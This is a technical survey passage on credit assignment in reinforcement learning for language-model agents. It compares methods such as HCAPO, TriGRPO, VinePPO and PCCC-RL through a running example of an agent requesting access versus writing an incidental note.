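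Zhao and colleagues prove that, on average, this never hurts. If we draw an action from the successful episodes instead of from the policy, the probability of success changes by

Var(Q(s, A)) / V(s)

where the variance is over the policy's own choices. In the access example the gain is 0.04/0.6 = 0.067, because two thirds of successful episodes contain a request and only half of all episodes do. For the note the variance is 0, so copying it gains nothing. The proof requires the matched states to include the history that the agent sees and the number of steps left. In the ALFWorld implementation, two states match if they have the same game, observation and list of available commands, so an attempt with 40 steps left can match one with 5.

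TriGRPO then uses three kinds of credit:

| Credit | Formula | Which attempts receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | (R − average for the task's group) / standard deviation | Attempts without an inserted action |
| Cross | (R − historical average for the task and its type) / fixed scale | Attempts without an inserted action |
| Node | R of the new branch − R of the original attempt | New branches |

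Zhao and colleagues apply node credit only to the actions that the agent takes after the insertion, although it appears to measure the inserted action's effect directly. Imitation learning slightly raises the probability of the inserted action, regardless of the node credit. For example, if the method inserts a request for access and the branch succeeds where the original failed, the note and all the other actions that follow receive the credit of +1, while the request gets the same kind of imitation update as an inserted note would.

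The measurement is also noisy because each comparison uses one branch and one original attempt. When two attempts both have access and differ only in the note, their results differ 32% of the time, and the node credit is then +1 or −1 by chance. The method has no way to hold this randomness fixed, which the replays in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* are meant to do. It also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

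Branching seems to work well for finding successes. Zhao and colleagues identified 40 ALFWorld tasks that the untrained 3-billion-parameter model failed in all 64 trials. After 150 training steps, the model trained with TriGRPO succeeded in 70.6% of attempts at these tasks without any inserted actions, compared with 38.1% for GRPO.

### How large are the gains?

Each paper reports a clear improvement over GRPO. The table gives the success rates in percent for GRPO and then for the new method, as each paper reports them:

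| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 71.1 → 95.7 | 73.4 → 96.9 | 64.1 → 81.3 | 75.4 → 82.4 |
| RELACE | 77.9 → 96.4 | 83.3 → 97.7 | 71.4 → 79.4 | 75.0 → 82.3 |
| TriGRPO | 72.8 → 88.3 | 77.6 → 93.8 | not tested | not tested |

GRPO's results vary between papers by up to 15 points for the same model and benchmark. On WebShop with the smaller model, HCAPO's 68.5% is 12 points higher than the GRPO result in the HCAPO paper and 3 points lower than the one in *RELACE*. We therefore can't rank the four methods by success rate or add together gains from different papers.

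Much of the variation comes from copied baselines. HCAPO and *RELACE* both take their comparison figures from earlier papers. Zhao and colleagues state that they trained all baselines under identical conditions, but their ALFWorld results for GRPO and GiGPO at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters match the older published figures to the decimal in every task category. They report the best of 31 checkpoints, all measured on the same 128 test tasks, which raises the score, and the older figures may not have been selected this way.

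These methods lead other step-level methods by much less than they lead GRPO. On ALFWorld, HCAPO beat GiGPO by 0.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, less than the variation between HCAPO's own runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TriGRPO beat GiGPO by 1.6 points, or two of the 128 tasks. GraphHCA was compared with GraphGPO, which credits each step by how much it shortens the route to success. On WebShop, the two tied at 81.3% with the smaller model, and GraphHCA led by 0.4 points with the larger one. Its lead on ALFWorld was clearer, at 4.7 points with the smaller model. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes and sees the board as an image, GraphHCA solved 84.0% of the puzzles, compared with 81.6% for GraphGPO and 71.1% for GRPO.

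Results were similar on question answering with a search engine. HCAPO's paper reports an average of 48.3% over seven question sets with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO. But the seven HCAPO scores listed in the paper average 47.3%, so the lead is 0.1 points. On questions that need several searches, TriGRPO beat GiGPO by 1.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. On ALFWorld, with a model from another family, TriGRPO scored 84.4% and GiGPO 87.5%, although TriGRPO used 26% fewer tokens.

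### Higher success and correct credit

A higher success rate doesn't show that a method credits the actions that caused success. Discounting and comparisons within a state can raise success rates even if many individual credits are wrong, since a shorter route usually leaves fewer chances for mistakes. Patil and colleagues counted how often Align-RUDDER gives the most credit to a step that the task requires, but none of the four papers does this for its own method. ALFWorld would allow such a check because the necessary steps are known in advance. To put a cooled potato on the table, for example, the agent must pick up a potato, cool it and put it down.

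The closest thing to such a check is unfavorable to HCAPO. An appendix to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the model easily identified the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave lower scores to earlier steps that were strictly necessary for success, such as walking to a place or opening a container. An access request is the same kind of preparatory step. To correct the low scores, the researchers average each step's weighted return with that of the next step. This raised ALFWorld success from 91.4% to 96.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The averaging passes credit back only one step, so it would not help a request made twenty steps before the agent used the permission.

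HCAPO's paper also reports that redundant actions, defined as those with a hindsight score of at most 0.9, became rarer during training. Because the same score helps to set the credit, the model could simply have learned to produce actions that it scores highly. The average length of WebShop episodes, which is measured without that score, fell to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. This suggests that the agent dropped some useless steps, but the discount also rewards shorter episodes directly.

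Chakrabarti and Indurthi are more cautious, stating that their weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". They leave the relationship between the scores and the usefulness of actions to future work. Their main diagnostic is the average weight, which stays very close to 1 throughout training, but dividing by the episode's average almost guarantees this. Their appendix lists the agent's steps in two successful episodes without the weights, so we can't see which steps received the most credit.

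### When finer credit did not help

Experiments that remove one component at a time give mixed evidence on whether finer credit caused the gains. The strongest evidence that it did comes from *GraphHCA*. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 71.1% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with only GRPO's credit, 92.5% with only the step credit, and 95.7% with both. The rest of the training procedure was the same, so the improvement over GRPO's credit alone came from the step credit.

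In TriGRPO, the largest contribution came from cross credit, which gives one number to a whole attempt. Removing it lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 93.8% to 81.9%, while removing node credit lowered it only to 89.8%. Cross credit compares an attempt with past results, so it gives a signal even when every attempt in the group fails, whereas GRPO gives none when all attempts in a group get the same reward. Some of the gains that papers attribute to better credit for individual steps could therefore come from fixing this problem, which a better baseline for the whole attempt could also do.

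Zhao and colleagues also tested whether results from the branches could improve credit for the steps that the branches shared. In the access example, this would mean crediting a request with the average result of all branches that started after it, which estimates the value of having access. Success fell from 93.8% to 88.3% with this method, and was also 88.3% when they used the best branch instead of the average. When they shuffled the credits at random among the shared sections, which kept the credits' overall size but removed any link between a section and its results, success was 87.5%.

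The real credits beat the shuffled ones by only one task out of 128, so the information in them was of little use to the learner. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from giving shared steps credit or blame for what happens later. Alternatively, estimates from a handful of branches may be too noisy to be worth adding. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026), which Chakrabarti and Indurthi cite, also addresses noise from small samples. With few attempts per state, a rare action that happened to precede a success can receive too large an advantage. The paper's method shrinks the estimates for actions that the agent took only a few times, and gives less weight to states where the same action led to widely varying results. In the access example, this would reduce the undue credit for a note that the agent wrote once,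 in an attempt that succeeded by luck. It would help much less with a note that appears in 95% of episodes. The rare action there is leaving the note out, and shrinking the estimate for that action removes what little evidence the group contains about whether the note matters.

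## How can a credit score be checked against an action's real effect?

A direct experiment can show whether a method credits the right actions. We save the state just before an action, then run the rest of the episode from there many times with that action and equally many times with a different one. The difference between the two success rates is the action's effect, and a correct credit score should match it on average.

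In the access example, about 80 of 100 runs that start with a request succeed, compared with 40 of 100 runs without one. The effect is 0.4, while the advantage is 0.2, because the advantage compares the request with the agent's usual choice. The result of the test therefore depends on what replaces the action:

| What replaces the request | Success rate with the replacement | Measured effect of the request |
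|---|---|---|
| The agent's usual choice | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| No request | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| The same request in other words | 0.8 | 0 |
| An invalid command that ends the episode | 0 | +0.8 |

A test of a credit score must compare the action with the same alternative that the score is defined against. For REINFORCE, hindsight credit assignment and COCOA, that alternative is an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The measured effect, like the advantage, also depends on the policy that finishes the episode.

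Zhang proves that the average difference between such runs is an unbiased estimate of the effect under certain conditions. Both runs must start from the same full state, both actions must be possible there, and the same policy, time limit and scoring rule must apply afterwards. A text log of the episode may not be enough to meet the first condition. Suppose an agent sees a status light that its log omits. It requests access when the light is red, which happens half the time, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

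- Agents that request access always succeed, and agents that don't request it succeed only under a green light. Requesting raises the success rate by 50 points.
- Agents that don't request access always succeed, and agents that do succeed only under a red light. Requesting lowers the success rate by 50 points.

No method that uses only the log can distinguish these worlds, so such a method cannot determine whether the request helps or harms. Restoring the light and trying the other action would show which it does.

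### VinePPO and the value network

A partial solution to a math problem is easy to restore, because the state is the text written so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's value network. At each reasoning step, the current model writes nine new continuations from that point, and the share that reach the right answer is the point's estimated value. A step's credit is the change in estimated value from its beginning to its end. This credit estimates the step's advantage because it compares the step with the model's usual behavior.

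Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested how accurately the value network estimated the value of each step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they ran 256 continuations from each step and treated the average result as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The value network's accuracy started low and reached 65% by the end of training, while VinePPO's estimates from nine continuations were correct 70–90% of the time. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same starting point. VinePPO identified the best of the five with high accuracy, while for most of training the value network did so only slightly more often than chance.

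The network scored well on the usual measure, with an explained variance (the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for) between 0.7 and 0.9. But a network could score this well by recognizing which problems are easy, without identifying which step of a solution helped. The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied later steps.

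Nine continuations still give only a rough estimate, because the result must be a multiple of one ninth. If the true success rate is 0.5, the estimate is never within 0.05 of it. The high accuracy must therefore come mostly from steps after which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In the access example, nine runs before the request and nine after it would give the request an average credit of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The note's credit would average 0, but in an episode with access it would have a standard deviation of 0.19. This is about half the noise of REINFORCE, and training still has to average out what remains.

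The extra continuations made each training iteration take up to five times as long for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as long for the larger model. But VinePPO needed fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger one.

### Replaying one message

An agent that uses tools or works with other agents has a state beyond its own text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, distinguish three cases. If the log records everything that affects what happens next, including tool responses and memory, restoring the log restores the state. If something random is missing from the log but can be redrawn from the same distribution, the estimate stays correct on average but becomes noisier. If something relevant is neither logged nor possible to redraw, the estimate is not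 guaranteed to be correct.

C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation) is for teams of language-model agents that communicate only through a log. It returns to the point just before a message, samples several alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. This difference estimates the message's advantage because the alternatives come from the agent's own policy.

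Chen and colleagues then compared this credit with an independent reference built from 16 new continuations per message. On a team of two agents solving mathematics problems, C3 used four continuations per message, and its ranking of the alternatives correlated with the reference at 0.69. Two such references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score this reference could show. A learned value model trained on the same runs reached 0.29, and training it on four times as many runs did not bring it up to C3's level.

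The results were much less reliable in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and measured how closely the two halves agreed on the ranking of the alternatives. For the first message in the chain, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten. The noise roughly doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the first message had little effect on the outcome in the longer chain. With ten agents, the true success rates of the alternatives had a standard deviation of about 5 points, while an average of four continuations had a noise of about 22 points. By the same figures, it would take about 65 continuations per message to make the noise as small as the differences.

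Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, apply replay to agents that answer questions by searching, reading and verifying passages. Their method, PCCC-RL (prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit), restores the state of the tools, then runs the chosen action once and an alternative once. The same frozen policy finishes both runs. The alternative may depend only on what came before the decision, not on the chosen action. Otherwise, the credit could favor the wrong action. In the access example, if the alternative to requesting were a reworded request and the alternative to not requesting were an invalid command, requesting would get a credit of 0 and not requesting a credit of 0.4.

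Replaying every action would be expensive, so PCCC-RL replays a random subset and predicts the rest. An action's credit is

d + (S / q) · (D − d)

where d is the predicted credit, q is the probability of replaying this action, S is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if not, and D is the difference between the two results. If the predictor gives the request 0.1 instead of the correct 0.2, and q is one quarter, the credit stays at 0.1 three times out of four. Otherwise it is 3.7, −0.3 or −4.3, depending on whether the chosen action did better than the alternative, equally well or worse. The average is exactly 0.2, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a few large corrections can dominate an update.

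They measured the credits' accuracy in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every action's exact effect. They tested 2,000 decisions and repeated the replay procedure 256 times for each. The typical error was 0.1160 for the predictor alone and 0.0666 after the corrections. An error of this size would leave the access request easy to recognize but could hide an effect of five points.

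More accurate credit also improved training, though slowly. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, PCCC-RL gave a correct answer with complete evidence in 56.7% and 36.8% of cases, compared with 52.5% and 33.0% for a method with the same amount of replay but no statistical correction. After a single update from identical data, the differences from a matched method were 0.12 and 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Replay measures an action's effect on the verifier's score, so it cannot correct errors in that score. Corrupting 20% of the verifier's labels lowered the second result from 36.8% to 30.2%.

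### Removing something instead of replacing it

Deleting a step is simpler than sampling a realistic alternative, but it measures a different effect. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, an earlier version of the work by Meng and colleagues, treats deleting a step, rewording it, replacing its evidence and altering a tool's response as separate interventions. In the access example, deleting the request measures the value of asking compared with not asking, and rewording it tests whether the wording matters. Changing the maintainer's response from "granted" to "refused" measures the value of the permission itself, including whether the agent uses it.

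Meng and colleagues used such edits to test whether their trained agent relied on the evidence it had found. When they removed the passage naming a museum founder's birthplace, their agent replied that the evidence didn't give the birthplace, while the comparison method still named the city. Across four kinds of edit that changed what the evidence supported, the agent responded correctly 69.4% of the time and the comparison method 63.8%. A score on the search action alone might not show whether the information the agent found affects its answer.

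*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) also accounts for the penalty of acquiring information. Its method, CREDIT, builds several situations that look the same to an agent but differ in a hidden fact. It replays the whole chain of acquiring, communicating and using information, with and without a query, and subtracts the query's penalty from its benefit. This comes close to directly testing the access request. If each request carried a delay penalty of 0.05, its effect compared with not requesting would be 0.35 instead of 0.4.

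Deleting a whole agent is a cruder intervention. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, credits the Thinker with the pair's result minus the Solver's result when it works alone. This measures how much the Thinker's presence helps, rather than how good one message is compared with others it might have written. Suppose the Solver succeeds 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the Thinker's average message. A poor message that leads to success 60% of the time then gets a credit of 0.1 on average, even though its advantage is −0.1.

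The offset from deleting an agent does not bias training, because the Solver's result alone does not depend on what the Thinker wrote and so acts as a baseline. But the offset makes the credits unsuitable for comparing different agents or decisions, and Chen and colleagues prove that it does not shrink with more runs. On the main mathematics benchmark, CCPO scored 1 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward for each of four models. On another benchmark, it lowered the score of one of those models from 57.5% to 45%.

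*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a single item in an agent's memory by restoring the same saved state in ALFWorld, running the agent's decision with and without the item, and comparing the results. In 86.9% of 1,041 such tests, removing the item produced no measurable change in behavior. The average benefit of a memory was 0.176 when the agent was in a failure state and 0.029 otherwise. A memory's apparent relevance to the current situation had a correlation of only −0.011 with its measured benefit, so a plausible link between a piece of information and a decision is weak evidence that the information mattered.

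Guo and colleagues acknowledge that removing one item at a time can miss a fact's importance. If two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, just as with the two sufficient permissions that motivate Shapley averaging. Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the test with different sets of other memories present. The measured effect also depends on the item's length and position in the prompt, not only its content.

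### Predicting the alternative

When nobody can try the alternative action, a model can predict its outcome. An ordinary world model simulates a new episode from the point of the decision, including all the random events. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead train counterfactual world models, which take the observed outcome as input and predict how it would differ if the agent had acted differently with the same random events. Their learning method, REINFORCE Look Back, uses the predicted returns as a baseline for the observed return.

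Predicting how a logged episode would change under a different action can be easier than simulating a new episode, because the model has to learn only what the action changes. In the access example, an ordinary world model has to learn how often maintainers grant requests. If it estimates the rate at 30% when the true rate is 50%, every comparison that depends on this rate is wrong. If a maintainer granted the request in the logged episode, a counterfactual model can keep that fact and predict what the agent would have achieved by leaving out the note. This advantage disappears if the agent never asked, because the log then contains little evidence of what the maintainer would have answered, and the model has to predict the answer.

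Kim and colleagues prove that counterfactual models need less data than ordinary ones when the environment's randomness is much harder to predict than the effects of actions, and they report better policies in such settings. The most direct way to train a counterfactual model requires pairs of episodes with different actions and the same luck, which usually means using a simulator. Without such pairs, they infer the luck by running a trained diffusion model backwards. Credit is guaranteed to be correct on average when the model is accurate, and their error bounds describe how a learned model's mistakes affect the credit.

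Asking a language model to rate contributions is the method least like an experiment. Li and colleagues also test SEPO, in which the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. These ratings adjust the reward each receives after an external check of the answer. The procedure doesn't measure what either model's contribution changed, and Li and colleagues describe it as an empirical method without theoretical guarantees. On the main benchmark, SEPO scored 59.2% with a small model, compared with 57.8% for a shared reward, and both scored 87% with a larger one. The hindsight scores in HCAPO and RELACE are also a model's assessment of an action, since neither method runs the alternative action.

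### How many runs a test needs

To detect a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, which is the chance of finding the difference if it exists, each of the two groups needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For the access request, with 0.8 against 0.4, this gives 7.85 × 0.4 / 0.16, or about 20 runs per group. For an action that raises success from 0.50 to 0.55, it gives about 1,560. The effect is eight times smaller, and the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect.

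It takes just as many runs to show that a suspected habit does nothing. No experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but it can exclude effects above a chosen size. If success is near 50% with or without the habit, excluding a benefit of five percentage points again takes about 1,570 runs per group, and excluding both a benefit and a harm of that size takes about 1,700. For the note in the access example, tested when the agent has access and succeeds 80% of the time, excluding a five-point benefit takes about 1,000 runs per group.

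These numbers apply to a single step. A run that restarts from a random step repeats about half the episode on average, so testing every step of the 64-turn, 131,000-token software episode that Zhang cites would cost:

| Effect to detect | Runs per group | Runs for 64 steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 against 0.4 | 20 | 2,560 | about 170 million |
| 0.55 against 0.50 | 1,560 | about 200,000 | about 13 billion |

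For a 200-step episode, the tests would take 8,000 and 624,000 runs. Testing many steps also produces false alarms. At a significance level of 5%, about three out of 64 steps that have no effect would appear to matter. A standard correction for this more than doubles the number of runs.

Using the same random draws with and without the note could greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. If everything random stayed the same, a useless note would never change the result. About 60 pairs of episodes without a single difference would then be enough to exclude an effect of five points with 95% confidence. Meng and colleagues share random draws between their two runs to reduce noise. But in a language model, changing a message alters the probabilities of all the words that follow, so the two runs soon diverge even with the same random numbers. A replay of the unchanged action can also differ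 from the original, so Zhang recommends first repeating identical runs to measure how much they differ.

The other way to reduce computation is to test fewer steps. *TCPO* (2026) limits its counterfactual checks to turns with high surprisal, meaning those the model gave a low probability. This would be a poor way to find habits. A note that the agent writes 95% of the time has a surprisal of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for a request it makes half the time, so the method would probably never check the note. PCCC-RL keeps a minimum replay probability for every action, so it still tests habits occasionally.

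### Situations that nobody can restore

Computing any of these numbers requires returning to the state before the action. That is possible for mathematics problems, text games and software in an isolated container, but not once an agent has sent an email, made a payment, published a package or deleted the only copy of a file. Live websites also change between runs. Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions require isolation or a reproducible emulator.

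Other people are even harder to restore to an earlier state. To test the access request with a real maintainer, we would have to send it 20 times, but the maintainer would remember the first request, so later runs would not start from the same state. A simulated maintainer can be reset before each run, but the measured effect then depends on how well the simulation matches real maintainers.

A randomized experiment on new episodes does not require restoring anything. The software could block the note in a random half of the agent's future tasks and compare the success rates. This takes the same number of runs per group as before, but it measures the note's average effect over many tasks rather than its effect in one particular episode. Every run also has real consequences. In the access example, randomly refusing access to a working agent would lower its success rate from 80% to 40% in the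 20 runs where access was refused.

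## Would these methods separate useful acquisition from incidental habits in long agent episodes?

On average, all the methods described so far would give the access request more credit than the progress note, and RUDDER with a good predictor would do so in every episode. Long agent episodes contain harder cases. In some, even an exact advantage doesn't distinguish a useful acquisition from an incidental habit, because the advantage depends on what the agent usually does and what it does next.

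Seven variations on the access example cover many of these cases. Unless otherwise stated, access raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, the agent requests it half the time, and the note has no effect.

- Independent habit: the agent writes a note half the time, whatever else it does.
- Habit that always accompanies an acquisition: the agent writes a note after every request and never otherwise.
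- Habit that leads to an acquisition: the note comes first, and the agent requests access with probability 0.9 after a note and 0.1 without one.
- Acquisition never used: the agent gains access but doesn't use it, so it succeeds 40% of the time either way.
- Acquisition that rarely pays: access matters in only one task out of 20, and the agent can't tell which. In the other tasks, it succeeds 60% of the time with or without access.
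- Two acquisitions that each suffice: the agent succeeds if it has either of two permissions, and it always requests both.
- Acquisition made almost always: the agent requests access in 95% of episodes.

The table gives the average credit of the action in question, assuming exact estimates and a state that records the note and the permission. Whole-episode reward means REINFORCE with a single baseline. Shapley credit and rollouts compare the action with the agent's usual choice, except where a cell lists a different comparison.

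| Case | Whole-episode reward | Return decomposition | Return- or reward-based hindsight | Shapley credit | Restored-state rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit that always accompanies an acquisition | +0.2, like the request | 0 with RUDDER, arbitrary with a reward model for each step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit that leads to an acquisition | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16, or 0 if every run requests access |
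| Acquisition never used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acquisition that rarely pays | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Two acquisitions that each suffice | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each, or +0.5 each if the baseline requests neither | 0 each, or 1 for omitting both |
| Acquisition made almost always | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02, or +0.4 if the baseline never asks | +0.02, or +0.4 against not asking |

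Most rows contain the same number in every column because the methods estimate the same advantage and differ mainly in noise.

A credit of 0 is correct for requesting access that the agent never uses, since the agent would succeed just as often without it. But this credit leaves the probability of the request unchanged, so training doesn't stop an agent from collecting permissions it doesn't need, as long as they do no harm.

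When the note always follows the request, hindsight credit assignment and RUDDER give the note no credit, because the request has already raised the chance of success by the time the agent writes the note. If the agent wrote the note first, the note would get the +0.2 instead, and the request, which would then be certain, would get 0.

Acquisition that is rarely useful is hard to detect with any method. The agent succeeds at its task 61% of the time when it requests access, compared with 60% under its usual behavior. A hindsight classifier would have to distinguish a 0.508 probability that the agent asked, given success, from its usual rate of 0.5. A rollout test of asking against not asking would need about 9,400 runs per group. Someone who knew which tasks required access could test only those, with 20 runs per group. Backups and emergency permissions probably belong in the same category.

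Shapley credit for the two sufficient permissions depends on the baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* uses the agent's own policy during training as the baseline. That policy always requests both permissions, so every replay contains both and neither gets credit. Each permission gets 0.5 only with a baseline that requests neither.

### A note that leads to a request

In the third row, the note comes first, and the agent usually requests access only if it has written one. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 after a note and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44 without one. It writes a note half the time, so its starting value is 0.6.

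| Choice | Probability | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the note | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.76 | +0.16 |
| Does not write the note | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Requests access after a note | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.8 | +0.04 |
| Does not request access after a note | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.4 | −0.36 |
| Requests access without a note | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.8 | +0.36 |
| Does not request access without a note | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.4 | −0.04 |

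An exact method therefore gives the note four times as much credit as the later request, although neither the maintainer nor the reviewer cares about the note. RUDDER's prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.76 at the note and then to 0.8 at the request. After a success, return-conditional hindsight gives the note a credit of 0.21 and the request 0.05. If the final verdict depends only on the permission, Shapley credit in the same episode is 0.255 for the note and 0.045 for the request.

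A least-squares reward model also leads to an advantage of +0.16 for writing the note. With enough data, the model assigns a reward of 0.4 to requesting access and 0 to the note. But the agent then learns long-term values from these rewards, and because writing the note makes the request more likely, the note's long-term value includes most of the request's reward.

These credits are all correct, because writing a note does raise the agent's chance of success given how it behaves now. The credit measures a dependence within the agent's own behavior, though, and the task itself doesn't require the note. An experimenter can test this by making the agent request access in every run and varying only the note. Success is then 0.8 with or without it.

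We might expect training to correct this, because the note would become worthless if the agent learned to ask without it. But the agent learns to write the note faster than it learns to do without it. Suppose that the policy has separate parameters for each choice. The average policy-gradient update to the log-odds of a two-way choice is then

(share of episodes that reach the choice) × p(1 − p) × (difference in Q between the two options)

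where p is the probability of one option. For the note this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08. For requesting access without a note it is 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.018, less than a quarter as large. As notes become more common, the agent also meets the situation without a note less often, so it has fewer chances to learn to ask there.

If we follow these average updates forward, by the time the agent writes a note in 95% of all episodes, it requests access in only about 16% of the episodes without one. By the time it requests access in half of the episodes without a note, fewer than one episode in 6,000 lacks a note. The agent ends up succeeding almost 80% of the time, with a permanent habit of writing a note before each request. A language-model agent that always writes a plan before it calls a tool might be in the same position. Its plans may help it think, or they may only have preceded its useful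 calls during training, and they receive positive credit in both cases.

### An acquisition the agent already makes

The last row shows the opposite problem, where a useful action gets almost no credit. If the agent requests access in 95% of episodes, its usual chance of success is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.78. The advantage of asking is 0.8 − 0.78 = +0.02, and the advantage of not asking is 0.4 − 0.78 = −0.38. Access still doubles the agent's chance of success, but most of the evidence for this comes from the 5% of episodes where the agent doesn't ask.

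| Probability of requesting | Advantage of requesting | Advantage of not requesting | Episodes with a request needed to detect its advantage | Groups of eight attempts that all request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 16 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | +0.02 | −0.38 | 1,600 | 66% |
| 0.99 | +0.004 | −0.396 | 40,000 | 92% |

The fourth column shows how many requests it takes for the advantage to reach twice the standard error of REINFORCE's average credit. The habitual note, which the agent writes 95% of the time, has an advantage of exactly 0. Over a few hundred episodes, we couldn't reliably tell the established acquisition's +0.02 from the habit's 0.

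The last column matters for GRPO and similar methods, which compare attempts at the same task. At a probability of 0.95, all eight attempts request access in two thirds of the groups, so those groups have no attempt without the request to compare against. Methods that average credit over shared steps have the same limit. *SALT* (2025) describes a failed household task in which walking to a countertop first got an advantage of −1.854. Successful attempts had taken the same step, so the method averaged the credits and raised the step's advantage to 0.138. Averaging keeps harmless steps from being penalized for a failure, but it also leaves a step that nearly every attempt shares with an advantage close to 0, whether or not the attempts needed it.

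The two kinds of action respond differently when their probability falls. If an update lowered the request's probability from 0.95 to 0.5, its advantage would rise to +0.2 and training would push the probability back up, which would not happen for the note. Making the agent skip the action in about 20 runs would also tell the two apart.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* lists a fixed reference policy as an alternative baseline to the agent's current policy. If the reference were an early version of the agent that asked half the time, the request would keep a credit of +0.2 however often the current agent asks. A least-squares reward model also preserves the difference between asking and not asking. It estimates a gap of 0.4 by directly comparing episodes with and without a request, so it works only while the data still contain some episodes without one.

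### What else blurs the line

A language-model agent often does several things in one message. If it writes a progress note and requests access in the same message, most step-level methods give both the same credit. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) train agents with one credit for each segment of an episode, such as a search query and the reasoning before it. They acknowledge that all tokens in a segment get the same credit, even when some contributed more than others. The note would thus get the request's +0.2 every time the two shared a message.

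Long episodes can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, notes that the software around a model can get through a long task with a short context by summarizing or discarding earlier steps, at some risk to correctness. Suppose the agent gains access at step 3 and a summary at step 60 leaves out the permission. If the value function is given only the summary, its estimate falls back to 0.6. The estimate rises again when the agent discovers that it can edit the file, so that later step gets credit for the discovery.

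The summary can also change which actions are useful. If the agent forgets that it has access and asks again, the second request looks needless in the full log but is sensible for an agent that knows only the summary. The first request then looks like an acquisition that was never used, unless the agent relied on its access before the summary.

In *TRACER*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often lost information leads to repeated tool calls. They studied a data-analysis agent at a large e-commerce company and trained a separate policy to decide how much of each tool output to keep. To credit each decision, a learned model compares the predicted cost of the chosen cut with that of keeping the whole output. When outputs were cut by summarization, the agent averaged 9.6 tool calls per task if half of every output was kept and 7.2 under the learned policy, with about the same success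 rate. The acting agent stayed fixed, so the drop came from better memory and not from a change in the agent's habits.

Only 10 of the 42 methods audited in Zhang's survey had a mechanism that explicitly responds to incomplete records of the state. Without one, a method may credit whichever recorded step happens to reveal the missing information.

Estimating credit from only a few attempts also introduces errors. *AdaStep* (2026) gives two examples from GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state. In a shopping task, the agent clicked the correct flavor in two successful attempts, one lasting 8 steps and the other 23. The click got +3.33 in the shorter attempt and −1.51 in the longer one. In a household task that required cooling, the agent cleaned a pot in four attempts, which didn't help with the cooling. The cleaning step got +4.13 in the attempt that later succeeded and −0.74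 in each of the three that failed. The average was +0.48, so an incidental action was rewarded in this group. Such errors should shrink over many groups, except for the part caused by discounting, which consistently favors actions in short episodes.

Finally, a language model uses the same parameters for all its behavior, so an update that makes one message more probable also affects similar messages. Training an agent to request access to one repository may make it request access to others, including those it never needs to edit. These unneeded requests have an advantage of 0, so their credit doesn't make them less probable. The calculations above leave out this effect because they assume that each choice has its own parameters, and even exact credit for every action wouldn't prevent it.

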